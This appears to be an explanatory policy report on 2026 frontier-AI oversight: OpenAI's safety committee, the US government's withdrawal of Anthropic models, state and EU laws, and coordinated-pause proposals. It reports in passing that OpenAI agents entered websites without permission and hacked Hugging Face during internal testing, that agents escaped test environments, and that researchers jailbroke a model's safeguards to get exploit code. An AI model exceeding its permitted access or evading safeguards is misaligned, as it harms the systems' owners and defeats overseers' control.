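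The Associated Press called the decision a delay, but Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, wrote that OpenAI had cancelled an October release. By November, the testing firm Artificial Analysis was ranking a new OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, near the top of its index.

Public accounts credit OpenAI's researchers and safety managers with the decision to hold the model back, and nobody has reported that the committee ordered it. The managers may have acted partly because they expected the committee to refuse the release. A veto can influence decisions in this way without being used, but outsiders cannot tell whether that happened or the managers reached the same conclusion on their own.

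Caution was also unusually easy for OpenAI at the time. The company had just disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without permission, Altman was calling for an industry-wide slowdown, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Releasing a more deceptive model that week would have been embarrassing. The decision is therefore weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do if its managers badly wanted to sell a model and only the committee wanted to stop it.

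Jackson gave OpenAI credit for the decision, which he called "seemingly unilateral", but objected that a private company should not be the one to make it. Even if Kolter's committee was involved, that would not fully answer his objection, because most of its members also help to run the company.

### Overlapping boards and missing staff

According to Not For Private Gain, Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit in September 2026 who did not also sit on the corporation's board. Altman sat on both boards. If the committee decides by majority, its three other members, all directors of the corporation whose releases they review, can outvote Kolter.

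The directors' legal duties reduce this conflict, since they may consider only the mission in safety and security matters on either board. But the same people approve the corporation's budgets and hear its sales forecasts at other meetings, and they probably can't set all of that aside during a safety review. The corporation's board also decides whether its own directors count as independent.

The agreements gave OpenAI a year, until late October 2026, to have a second director who served only on the nonprofit's board. As of early September, it had not named one. It had appointed two new directors in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, but put each on both boards. Each runs a company that OpenAI features on its website as a customer. A second separate director would help the nonprofit as a whole, but the agreements do not require that person to join the committee, so OpenAI could comply in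 full and leave Kolter in the same position.

The nonprofit also has a financial interest in growth. Its stake was worth close to $200bn by September 2026, and it will receive additional shares if the corporation's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warned in 2025 that this deadline might bias the committee towards speed. The committee's members don't receive the money themselves, so the effect is probably weaker than that of a personal shareholding. But the proceeds would go to charity, which gives members a respectable reason to approve a profitable release.

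The committee's lack of staff may be a bigger problem. All four members serve part-time and have other jobs. OpenAI's safety work on Astra included a simulation of more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, and the members cannot check work on that scale. Most of the real authority will therefore remain with the employees who ran the tests.

The agreements require the corporation to give the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode told the Associated Press in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff. Ten months later he signed a report by Not For Private Gain, which found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to oversee the corporation. The nonprofit had hired people to give away money, but it still had no chief executive. OpenAI may have assigned employees to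 help the committee without announcing it, although employees who report to management are a poor substitute for the committee's own staff.

OpenAI has only partly answered these criticisms. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in Musk v. Altman that the corporation "does AI research and ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". He was asked about research staff, so he may not have meant to describe the committee. Still, his description of the nonprofit is odd, because its most important remaining power is to stop the corporation's releases.

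OpenAI must publish a report on its mission at least once a year, and a fuller answer could come in that report. It had published none by early September, and the first was due around the end of October. Not For Private Gain asked the company to disclose in it when the committee had delayed a model, what staff and money the committee had, and what the committee had learned about the Hugging Face intrusion and when. The group also wanted confirmation that the committee's rights would survive a sale of shares to the public, which OpenAI was reportedly planning for 2027 or sooner.

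### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Because OpenAI officially discloses so little, outsiders learn about its models largely from its employees and the evaluators it invites in. METR, for example, worked with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate how the agents behaved in the Hugging Face intrusion. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

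OpenAI and the three safety researchers it fired disagree about the reason for the dismissals, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers reject that account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job.

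Both accounts could be partly true. A company that gives evaluators access to secret models needs rules about what its staff may pass on, and a researcher could break them while sincerely trying to inform an evaluator. Managers could also enforce the rules more strictly against people whose findings were unwelcome. Deciding between these explanations would require the investigation's findings and the messages.

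Whoever is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell outsiders. The three researchers wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement over safety. That would hurt Kolter's committee as well as METR, because the committee's contact with the safety teams is its best check on what managers say. OpenAI's framework lets any employee report a suspected violation through the company's own procedure, but a written guarantee that staff may take any safety concern straight to Kolter, who does not work for the company, would protect that contact better.

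## The US government as reviewer of new models in 2026

In June 2026, the US government made Anthropic withdraw two new models and got OpenAI to hold back a third. Unlike Anthropic's Trust and OpenAI's safety committee, which were created by the companies they check, the government was a reviewer that neither company had set up or could dissolve. Neither company knew exactly what would satisfy it.

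### The executive order of 2 June

The government became involved because of Claude Mythos Preview, the model whose hacking ability had led Anthropic to limit its release in April. Officials drafted an executive order in May, but President Trump put off signing it because he was concerned it could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). According to Tech Policy Press, the May draft let the government examine a model for up to 90 days, while the order Trump signed on 2 June allows 30.

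The White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) covers hacking but not other dangers such as biological weapons. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified test of what models can do in cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. Operators of critical infrastructure could then use the model to fix their systems before attackers get access to the model.

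The Commerce Department already had a testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which had examined models from Anthropic and OpenAI by agreement since 2024. The order doesn't mention CAISI, but it lists CAISI's parent agency among several to be consulted. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) thought the new assessments might build on CAISI's work. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found it unclear how the technical work would be divided, and noted that the order relies on existing budgets.

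Taking part is voluntary. The order explicitly does not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and it names no official who may refuse a release. The government had less formal power over a launch than OpenAI's four-member committee.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive work. The US government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the release.

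Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive under export control law. It barred every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the letter cited national security but gave no details of the concern.

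The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tried could write the same code. If that is right, the Amazon report was poor evidence that Fable was more dangerous than products already on sale. Anthropic had an interest in the result, but several of those models came from other companies, so anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison.

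The decision also seems to have bypassed the people who had tested the model. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both the original and later safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Sexton (2026) writes in *Check Before Launch*, a paper for the think tank Third Way, that the officials who received the warning had not been involved in the earlier evaluations.

The government's action has a reasonable defence. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest shareholders and had little reason to exaggerate. Officials may also have had classified information, and when a widely available model might help attackers, it can make sense to suspend it first and investigate afterwards. But export controls were a poor fit for the problem. American criminals can use a jailbreak as easily as foreign criminals can, and the directive also covered Mythos 5, although the report was about the safeguards on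 Fable.

### What Anthropic conceded

The government lifted its restrictions in two steps. On 26 June it let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quoted a letter of 30 June in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that exporting either model no longer required a licence. Fable 5 became available again the next day, after a 19-day absence. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* said it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

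Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, at the price of flagging more harmless coding requests. It also made a set of promises about future models:

- Government testers would get expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and Anthropic staff would work beside them.
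- Anthropic would tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and let them test the fixes.
- It would supply computing power for government testing and research.
- It would help write a voluntary security standard for the industry.

Some of the listed concessions continued almost two years of joint testing, so the list probably overstates how much Anthropic gave up. The classifier is the only concession that clearly changed Fable, and if Anthropic's comparison with other models is correct, it made the public only slightly safer.

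### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. Two White House offices, the National Cyber Director's and the one for science and technology policy, wanted the company to start with a small group of approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. The Decoder reported that Sam Altman told staff in a memo that officials would approve access "on a customer by customer basis".

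The preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). On 7 July officials gave permission for a wider launch, and the model went on general release two days later. The request delayed the general release by about two weeks.

OpenAI published the only detailed public safety case. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it judged that the model fell short of the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking. The model had found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but had not built a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI accepted the limited preview as a short-term step but objected to making it the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from defenders as well as from everyone else.

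OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, but other evidence suggests that the company felt it had little choice. According to The Information, Altman told employees that going along was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible. A source cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* said that Washington had cautioned OpenAI against releasing the model without approval. Altman spoke to staff less than two weeks after Anthropic's shutdown, which very likely influenced him.

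*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, 2026) reports that a White House official denied that the administration approves releases. The denial accurately describes the order, but it is hard to reconcile with officials deciding which customers could use GPT-5.6.

### A framework that only some companies have seen

On 4 August, officials showed the finished framework to a group of large AI companies, which agreed to it. The administration decided not to publish it. The table compares the public order with what people briefed on the framework told reporters, mainly in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026).

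| What a developer would want to know | The order of 2 June | The August framework, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | Those above a classified threshold for hacking ability | Closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, with no clear definition of either term |
| Who reviews them? | The NSA's director decides which models count; nobody has the job of judging whether a model is safe to release | Officials from several agencies |
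| What happens to the model during review? | Confidentiality and security protections apply | High-security storage, detailed access logs, limits on use by the company's own employees |
| Who gets early access afterwards? | "Trusted partners" chosen with the developer | Unclear, including whether foreign governments qualify |
| Can a developer appeal? | No procedure | No procedure reported |

The limit on employees is the most surprising item because it would restrict internal deployment for up to a month. But officials also asked to receive models as close to launch as possible, so the restriction would start late. It would not have stopped the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

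Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued for it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). On 30 October the National Cyber Director's office refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. One is a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework*). The government claimed three exemptions for it, including those for classified information and internal deliberation. The deliberation exemption looks weak for a finished policy that officials have already presented to the companies.

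### How this differs from precommitment

Anthropic and OpenAI did not choose the government as their reviewer, unlike Ulysses, who arranged his own restraint and knew when he would need it. Anthropic had, however, worked with officials for ten weeks on the approach behind the order. It also agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

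A company that overrode this reviewer would have risked prosecution, because defying an export control order can be a crime and a company that ignored a request could expect an order to follow. Unlike the fixed override cost in the invented example, the threat of prosecution keeps most of its force as a model becomes more valuable, because executives cannot pay to make it go away. This helps explain why Anthropic took a product off the market within hours while publicly insisting there was no good reason to.

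In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the government had real authority but not formal authority. The June order left release decisions with the companies, yet OpenAI waited for permission. But like a board, the government had trouble getting its own information. It learned of the jailbreak from Amazon's work, and CAISI, its specialist tester, has a budget of only $15m.

One of the main benefits of a rule is that developers can prepare to meet it, and the government's unpredictability removed that benefit. Anthropic's old policy set conditions for release, and the company's engineers built defences to meet them. Nobody could have prepared in that way for the directive of 12 June, because Fable had already been through weeks of testing with the government's help. Developers could learn from the episode to consult officials early and stay on good terms with them.

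The government had not bound itself either. It could impose restrictions, relax them for selected customers or lift them without explanation. An administration worried about falling behind China could approve a dangerous model, and outsiders would have no published standard by which to tell. McCallum's objection to central bank contracts applies here in a slightly different form, because the government can still give in to temptation even though the developer can no longer do so by itself.

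### Whether this amounts to licensing

In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal site Lawfare, Adam Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and lists basic questions that the secret framework leaves open, such as which models it covers. He had made the argument more fully in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. He accepts that no single step created a licence, but argues that officials were deciding what standards models must meet, who could use them early and when the public could have them. He sees the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every later developer.

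This complaint extends beyond the administration's opponents. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, also concluded that a supposedly voluntary programme had become compulsory preapproval.

Just Security had pointed out that the president could not lawfully create a permit system by order alone, and expected courts to block any attempt. The administration instead used an existing export control law against Anthropic and made an informal request to OpenAI. Both companies complied, which left courts little to rule on, and the restrictions ended within weeks.

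The administration says that advanced AI creates national security problems that agencies must handle together, and that it can do this by working with industry without "overly burdensome regulation". *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) reports that the administration denied on social media that it was conducting oversight of AI models. The concern about hacking is well founded, since Anthropic had restricted Mythos because of it. The denial of oversight is much less convincing after the events of June, which fit Conner's description well. It is harder to say whether the framework also fits that description, because outsiders do not know what happens to a company that declines to take part.

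### Political use and protection of incumbents

The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic when it issued the directive. The Defense Department had been fighting in court since early 2026 to designate the company a "supply chain risk" after a contract disagreement. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says the dispute made it hard to tell a safety decision from an attempt to crush a company officials disliked. Sexton asks whether officials would have treated a similar report about OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the same way.

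The restrictions on GPT-5.6 two weeks later are some evidence against a vendetta, since OpenAI was on better terms with the White House. However, OpenAI received a request and a short delay, while Anthropic received an order and lost a product its customers were already using. The public evidence is not enough to establish the motive. Published criteria would have made the motive easier to judge, because people could have checked whether both models met the same test.

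Conner worries that a president could in future use such discretion to, for instance, give one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and withhold it from the other's. Nobody has reported anything of the kind. The conservative James Madison Institute has a similar fear but draws a different conclusion. It expects any regulatory choke point to become "a tool of political power" and would rather keep voluntary testing at CAISI.

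The effect on competition is uncertain. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that smaller developers and those that publish their models' weights fear customers will prefer products with apparent government approval. But the framework excludes open models, which spares their makers a month's delay and could help them catch up. The review therefore also misses the open models from Chinese companies that worry Washington most. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that some firms may stay out because nobody has told them enough about the review to join it.

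### Disagreement behind closed doors

Anthropic still maintained at the end of June that the Amazon technique exposed only routine defensive work, and OpenAI objected to the process while following it. Negotiation with officials ended each standoff. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) described this negotiation as happening "case-by-case, in real time".

Private bargaining has some advantages. It took less than three weeks in each case, whereas a lawsuit or a formal rule could have taken far longer, and officials could discuss security flaws without making them public. But the public learned little about why a model had become acceptable. The developer might have made it safer, or might only have reassured officials. De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing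 its assessments of models within days of the June order. She adds that about 100 organisations had privileged access to new models by August, and that nobody had published the criteria for choosing them.

### Proposals for a predictable review

Sexton wants Congress to replace this bargaining with mandatory vetting. Before a frontier model's launch, an independent evaluator would have to decide whether it was safe to release, and a model that failed could not go on sale. The law would use a model's training and capabilities to define whether it was covered. Decisions to block would be temporary and reversible where possible, and the public would see as much of the reasoning as security allowed. Defenders of critical infrastructure would get approved models first.

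Sexton considers two possible evaluators, CAISI and licensed private auditors. CAISI could use classified information and has a natural place in government, but its decisions might be slow, and a president could pressure it, as officials did in June. Private auditors would be more independent of the White House, but the developers they audited would pay them, which could make them lenient. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July, such auditors would report an imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary, who could then suspend the model. Sexton objects that the bill doesn't require anyone to decide before launch whether to block a model. Either approach would need a much stronger CAISI, for which he proposes a budget of at least $100m a year.

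De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, focuses on procedure. She would publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review but keep the tests secret, so that developers could plan without being able to tailor their models to the tests. Export rules have long worked this way, with public limits on the strength of encryption and classified methods of assessing it. She also wants written reasons for decisions and a right of appeal to another authority.

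Her most contentious proposal would let a developer release a model when the review period ends, unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why. This would prevent officials from delaying a company indefinitely by doing nothing. It would also weaken a reviewer that lacks the staff to finish in time, because the developer could wait for the deadline to pass. By Aghion and Tirole's reasoning, an ill-informed reviewer has the most leverage when the default is refusal and the developer must produce the evidence. A default of release therefore makes sense only if Congress first funds enough testers to finish reviews in 30 days.

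## Laws and proposals that bind developers from outside

By December 2026 Congress had passed none of these proposals, but three American states and the European Union had their own laws on frontier AI. The state laws fine developers for breaking the frameworks they have published. Fines make breaking a framework more expensive, but they don't reduce the pressure to compete, so researchers and some of the developers have proposed rules that would slow all the leading companies together.

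### Four laws compared

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for preventing catastrophic risks and follow it. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to frontier developers with more than $500m in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier developers. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission inspect general-purpose models and restrict their access to the market, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026).

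| Law | What a large developer owes | Who judges | Can anyone block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | A published framework that it follows; incident reports within 15 days; protection for whistleblowers | The attorney general, who can sue after a breach | No |
| RAISE Act (New York) | A published framework; incident reports within 72 hours | The state, after a breach | No |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Similar duties, plus a yearly audit from 2028 | Independent auditors and the state | No |
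| AI Act (EU) | Assessment and reduction of the risks from its most capable models | The European Commission | Yes, within the EU |

New York can fine a developer up to $1m for a first violation, and California's penalties could reach millions of dollars. These are small sums for these developers. In the invented example, a developer with $1bn to gain and $20bn to lose released its model if the chance of disaster was below 5%. A guaranteed fine of $1m would lower that limit to 4.995%.

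The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. If the invented developer had a turnover of $20bn, the maximum fine would be $600m, and the limit would fall to 2%.

Nobody yet knows how readily the Commission will use these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think a research exemption puts such testing outside the law. If they are right, the strictest of the four laws covers release decisions much better than internal testing.

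### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 faced its first public test within six weeks of taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Sam Altman said was the first to reach the "High" level for hacking under the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore the law. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports both sides' arguments.

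The complaint depends on a part of the framework about models that might act against their developer. OpenAI had promised that a model with High hacking ability would have safeguards against behaviour such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project saw no sign that OpenAI had put these safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the safeguards were necessary only when High hacking ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. But the company also called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with the model.

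Nathan Calvin of Encode answered that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. OpenAI accepts that it has no definitive test for autonomy. It relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group.

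OpenAI may well have intended the rule the way it says it did. The timing is harder to defend, because a rule does little to restrict a company that can settle its meaning on the day of a release. OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and assessed whether the model fell under it. SB 53 leaves those tasks with the developer, and an outsider makes the final decision only if the attorney general sues.

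The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No lawsuit or fine is publicly known. In September, Not For Private Gain still wrote only that "some have claimed" the release broke the law. The complaint embarrassed OpenAI for a while but has produced no ruling that other developers could learn from.

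Two modest changes would make such cases easier to decide. A legislature could tell courts to read unclear promises against the company that wrote them, as courts often do with contracts. It could also require developers to publish any clarification some weeks before a release that depends on it.

### Whether enforceable promises get weaker

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described SB 53 as a low floor. The law requires a developer to pick a safety plan, tell the truth about it and change it when necessary. It punishes a developer for breaking a strict promise but not for making a weak one, so a cautious lawyer would advise promising less.

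OpenAI's conduct fits this prediction. In May 2026 it published a Frontier Governance Framework, written specifically for SB 53 and the EU's code of practice, and kept its older Preparedness Framework alongside it. OpenAI can be penalized under SB 53 for violating the new framework. Not For Private Gain found that the new framework leaves out several of the old one's commitments.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
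|---|---|---|
| A model that reaches a Critical level | OpenAI stops developing it further, by the group's reading | No such commitment |
| Outside testing | OpenAI works with third parties on evaluations and on attempts to break its safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| The Safety Advisory Group | Determines the threats, whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether safeguards suffice | Does not have this assigned role |
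| Models in internal use | Covered | Mostly outside its scope, which is largely models that OpenAI deploys externally |

The first and last rows matter most because they concern pause decisions and internal deployment, where promises are hardest to keep. If the group has read both documents correctly, California can punish OpenAI for breaking some of its promises about releases but probably not for continuing to train a Critical model.

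It is less clear that the law caused the difference. OpenAI published the new framework three months after the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint and may have been responding to it, but the company also needed a document for European regulators, whose powers were due to begin in August. OpenAI also kept the stricter Preparedness Framework and was following it when it slowed work on Astra that summer. If the new framework had replaced the Preparedness Framework for legal purposes, nobody could have fined OpenAI for breaking the stricter one.

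A weak promise backed by a fine may still restrain a company more than a strong promise without one. The danger is that staff gradually come to treat only the enforceable document as binding, because missing a target in it has legal consequences, while missing a target in the other document requires only an explanation. Audits like those in Illinois would catch a company that ignored its framework, but not one that followed a framework that demanded little.

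The obvious fix is for the law to specify more of the content. Anthropic proposed something similar in June 2026. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* would require developers to publish regular risk reports and engage at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review of them. As with Anthropic's own external reviews, the main sanction would be embarrassment.

### Coordinated pausing

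All of this concerns one company and its own promises. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, tried to solve the competitor's problem as well. The two GovAI researchers wanted to know what should happen when a test finds a sufficiently dangerous capability, and proposed that every frontier developer should stop related work, not only the one that found it. Their scheme has five steps:

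1. Developers or outside testers evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding flaws in software or designing biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it. The developer also pauses work on similar models, restricts access to any that customers already use, and publishes no related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure, from the company itself, a public announcement or a third party such as a shared auditor. They pause their own similar models in the same way.
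4. During the pause, the developer isolates the model, guards it against theft, investigates why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. The companies resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds.

The pause, unlike a general moratorium, begins only when there is evidence of danger, and it can happen again each time a model fails. This makes it easier to defend to people who doubt the danger, but also makes the scheme depend heavily on the test. Alaga and Schuett want a high threshold because a pause is intrusive, but they also want to avoid missing a dangerous model, and they leave open how to balance the two. They also don't settle how to decide which models are "similar", and competitors would certainly dispute this.

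A developer can withdraw a model from its own servers, but once it has published the weights, it cannot withdraw the copies on other people's computers. Alaga and Schuett therefore say that participants should not publish the weights of frontier models.

The paper describes four versions of a pausing scheme. The first is voluntary and relies on public pressure. In the second, developers agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions. In the third, each developer signs a contract with the same auditor and agrees to pause if any client's model fails. The fourth makes testing and pausing legal duties, so it is the only version that binds companies that don't want to join. A company that leaves the voluntary version would face some criticism, whereas breaking the auditor's contract could bring a lawsuit and breaking the law could bring a fine or worse.

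OpenAI carried out part of the scheme on its own when it paused some of its work on Astra in August 2026. Its announcement could have served as the notice in step 3, but nothing obliged Google, Anthropic or xAI to test their own models for the same hacking ability or to wait while OpenAI built its defences.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

By then, many people inside the companies wanted a way to slow down together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) traces the change over the summer. On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, saying that Claude wrote more than 80% of its internal code. The Hugging Face intrusion followed in July.

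A week after OpenAI disclosed the intrusion, employees of several companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, counted over 1,200 signatories the next day, including senior executives. The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. They did not ask it to slow development yet or promise to do so themselves.

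Employees who want a slowdown might ask for tools first because developers can face a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two developers each gain 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. A developer that races alone gains 4, and one that slows alone gains nothing. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 1 instead of 3.

A penalty worth more than 1 for racing makes slowing down the better choice whatever the rival does. If the rival slows down, racing brings less than the 3 a company would get by slowing down too. If the rival races, racing brings less than the 0 it would get by slowing down alone. But if inspectors catch only half the companies that race, the penalty has to be worth more than 2. Being better able to see what a rival is training therefore allows a smaller penalty.

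OpenAI backed the letter as a company. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it said that AI might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to government-led work on the tools. That support was easy to give because it doesn't commit OpenAI to do anything on any particular date. Mowshowitz argues for the letter on the grounds that, without groundwork, governments may be unable to coordinate when they need to, or may have to use much worse methods.

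### Amodei's plan

In September, Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. He proposed putting evaluators inside the companies, having democratic governments and industry govern the pace together, and seeking coordination with China. His second essay, published on 30 November, outlined a federal law based on these proposals.

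The law would rest on five principles. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, explains most of them:

- A developer would assess the risks of each new frontier model when it began training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or third parties licensed by them, would test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons and loss of control. The government could block a release or an internal training run.
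- Outside evaluators with access like an employee's would check that safety practices worked as the company described them, much as bank supervisors keep examiners on site.
- A developer would wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei suggests perhaps 60 to 90 days.
- A qualified agency would stop models that reached certain levels of capability without safety and security to match.

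The power over training runs is the most important departure from current law. A board or regulator that controls only releases would act too late if a model escaped or helped build its successor inside the company. Parekh says the second and fifth principles together come close to "a license to train", because the agency could act even when no harm was imminent. He is surprised that this got less attention than the waiting period.

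Amodei also wants a defined administrative procedure to prevent officials from making arbitrary or secret decisions. Anthropic had reason to ask for this after June, when the government had the company's models withdrawn without explaining why.

In September, Amodei considered limiting the computing power that companies could use to make models more capable. He now prefers to base limits on capability levels, because a company can then earn permission to continue by making its models safer. But an agency would find it harder to measure how dangerous a model is than to count chips.

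OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours later. According to Parekh, Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, which developers would raise only as safeguards proved effective. They gave government no role and named nobody to enforce the limits. The proposal is closer to Alaga and Schuett's first version and has the same weakness.

### What Anthropic does alone

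Anthropic has already taken some of these steps. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company delayed the first stage of training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on security and alignment. No incident caused the delay. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff, including several senior capabilities leaders, to safety and security work.

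After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on future models. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, notes that this is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says it may get longer.

The difference between the 14-day and 90-day waits roughly shows how much Anthropic will give up unless its rivals do the same. Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A 14-day wait would use up a small part of such a lead, while a 90-day wait could use up all of it. Anthropic therefore leaves the longer wait, and the outside power to stop its training, to a law that would apply to everyone. This is consistent with Karnofsky's argument against pausing alone.

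The steps are also easy to reverse. Amodei writes that Anthropic hopes to formalise them over time, and the latest version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from July, predates the waiting period. If California can enforce only what a developer puts in its framework, the state probably could not fine Anthropic for cutting the waiting period from 14 days to three.

### The charge of regulatory capture

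David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself, often by making it too expensive for newcomers to compete, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Terry (2026) similarly wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published in the conservative National Review, that Amodei wants the government to impose his proposed rules on all his competitors, and that people outside Anthropic had shown little enthusiasm for the rules.

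The suspicion is reasonable. Anthropic was ahead when Amodei first proposed slowing down, and a slowdown that kept every company in its current position would benefit the leader. Permanent evaluators and strong security also cost a small company proportionally more than a large one. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, supported Amodei in September, but this does not reduce the suspicion, because established companies would all benefit from keeping newcomers out.

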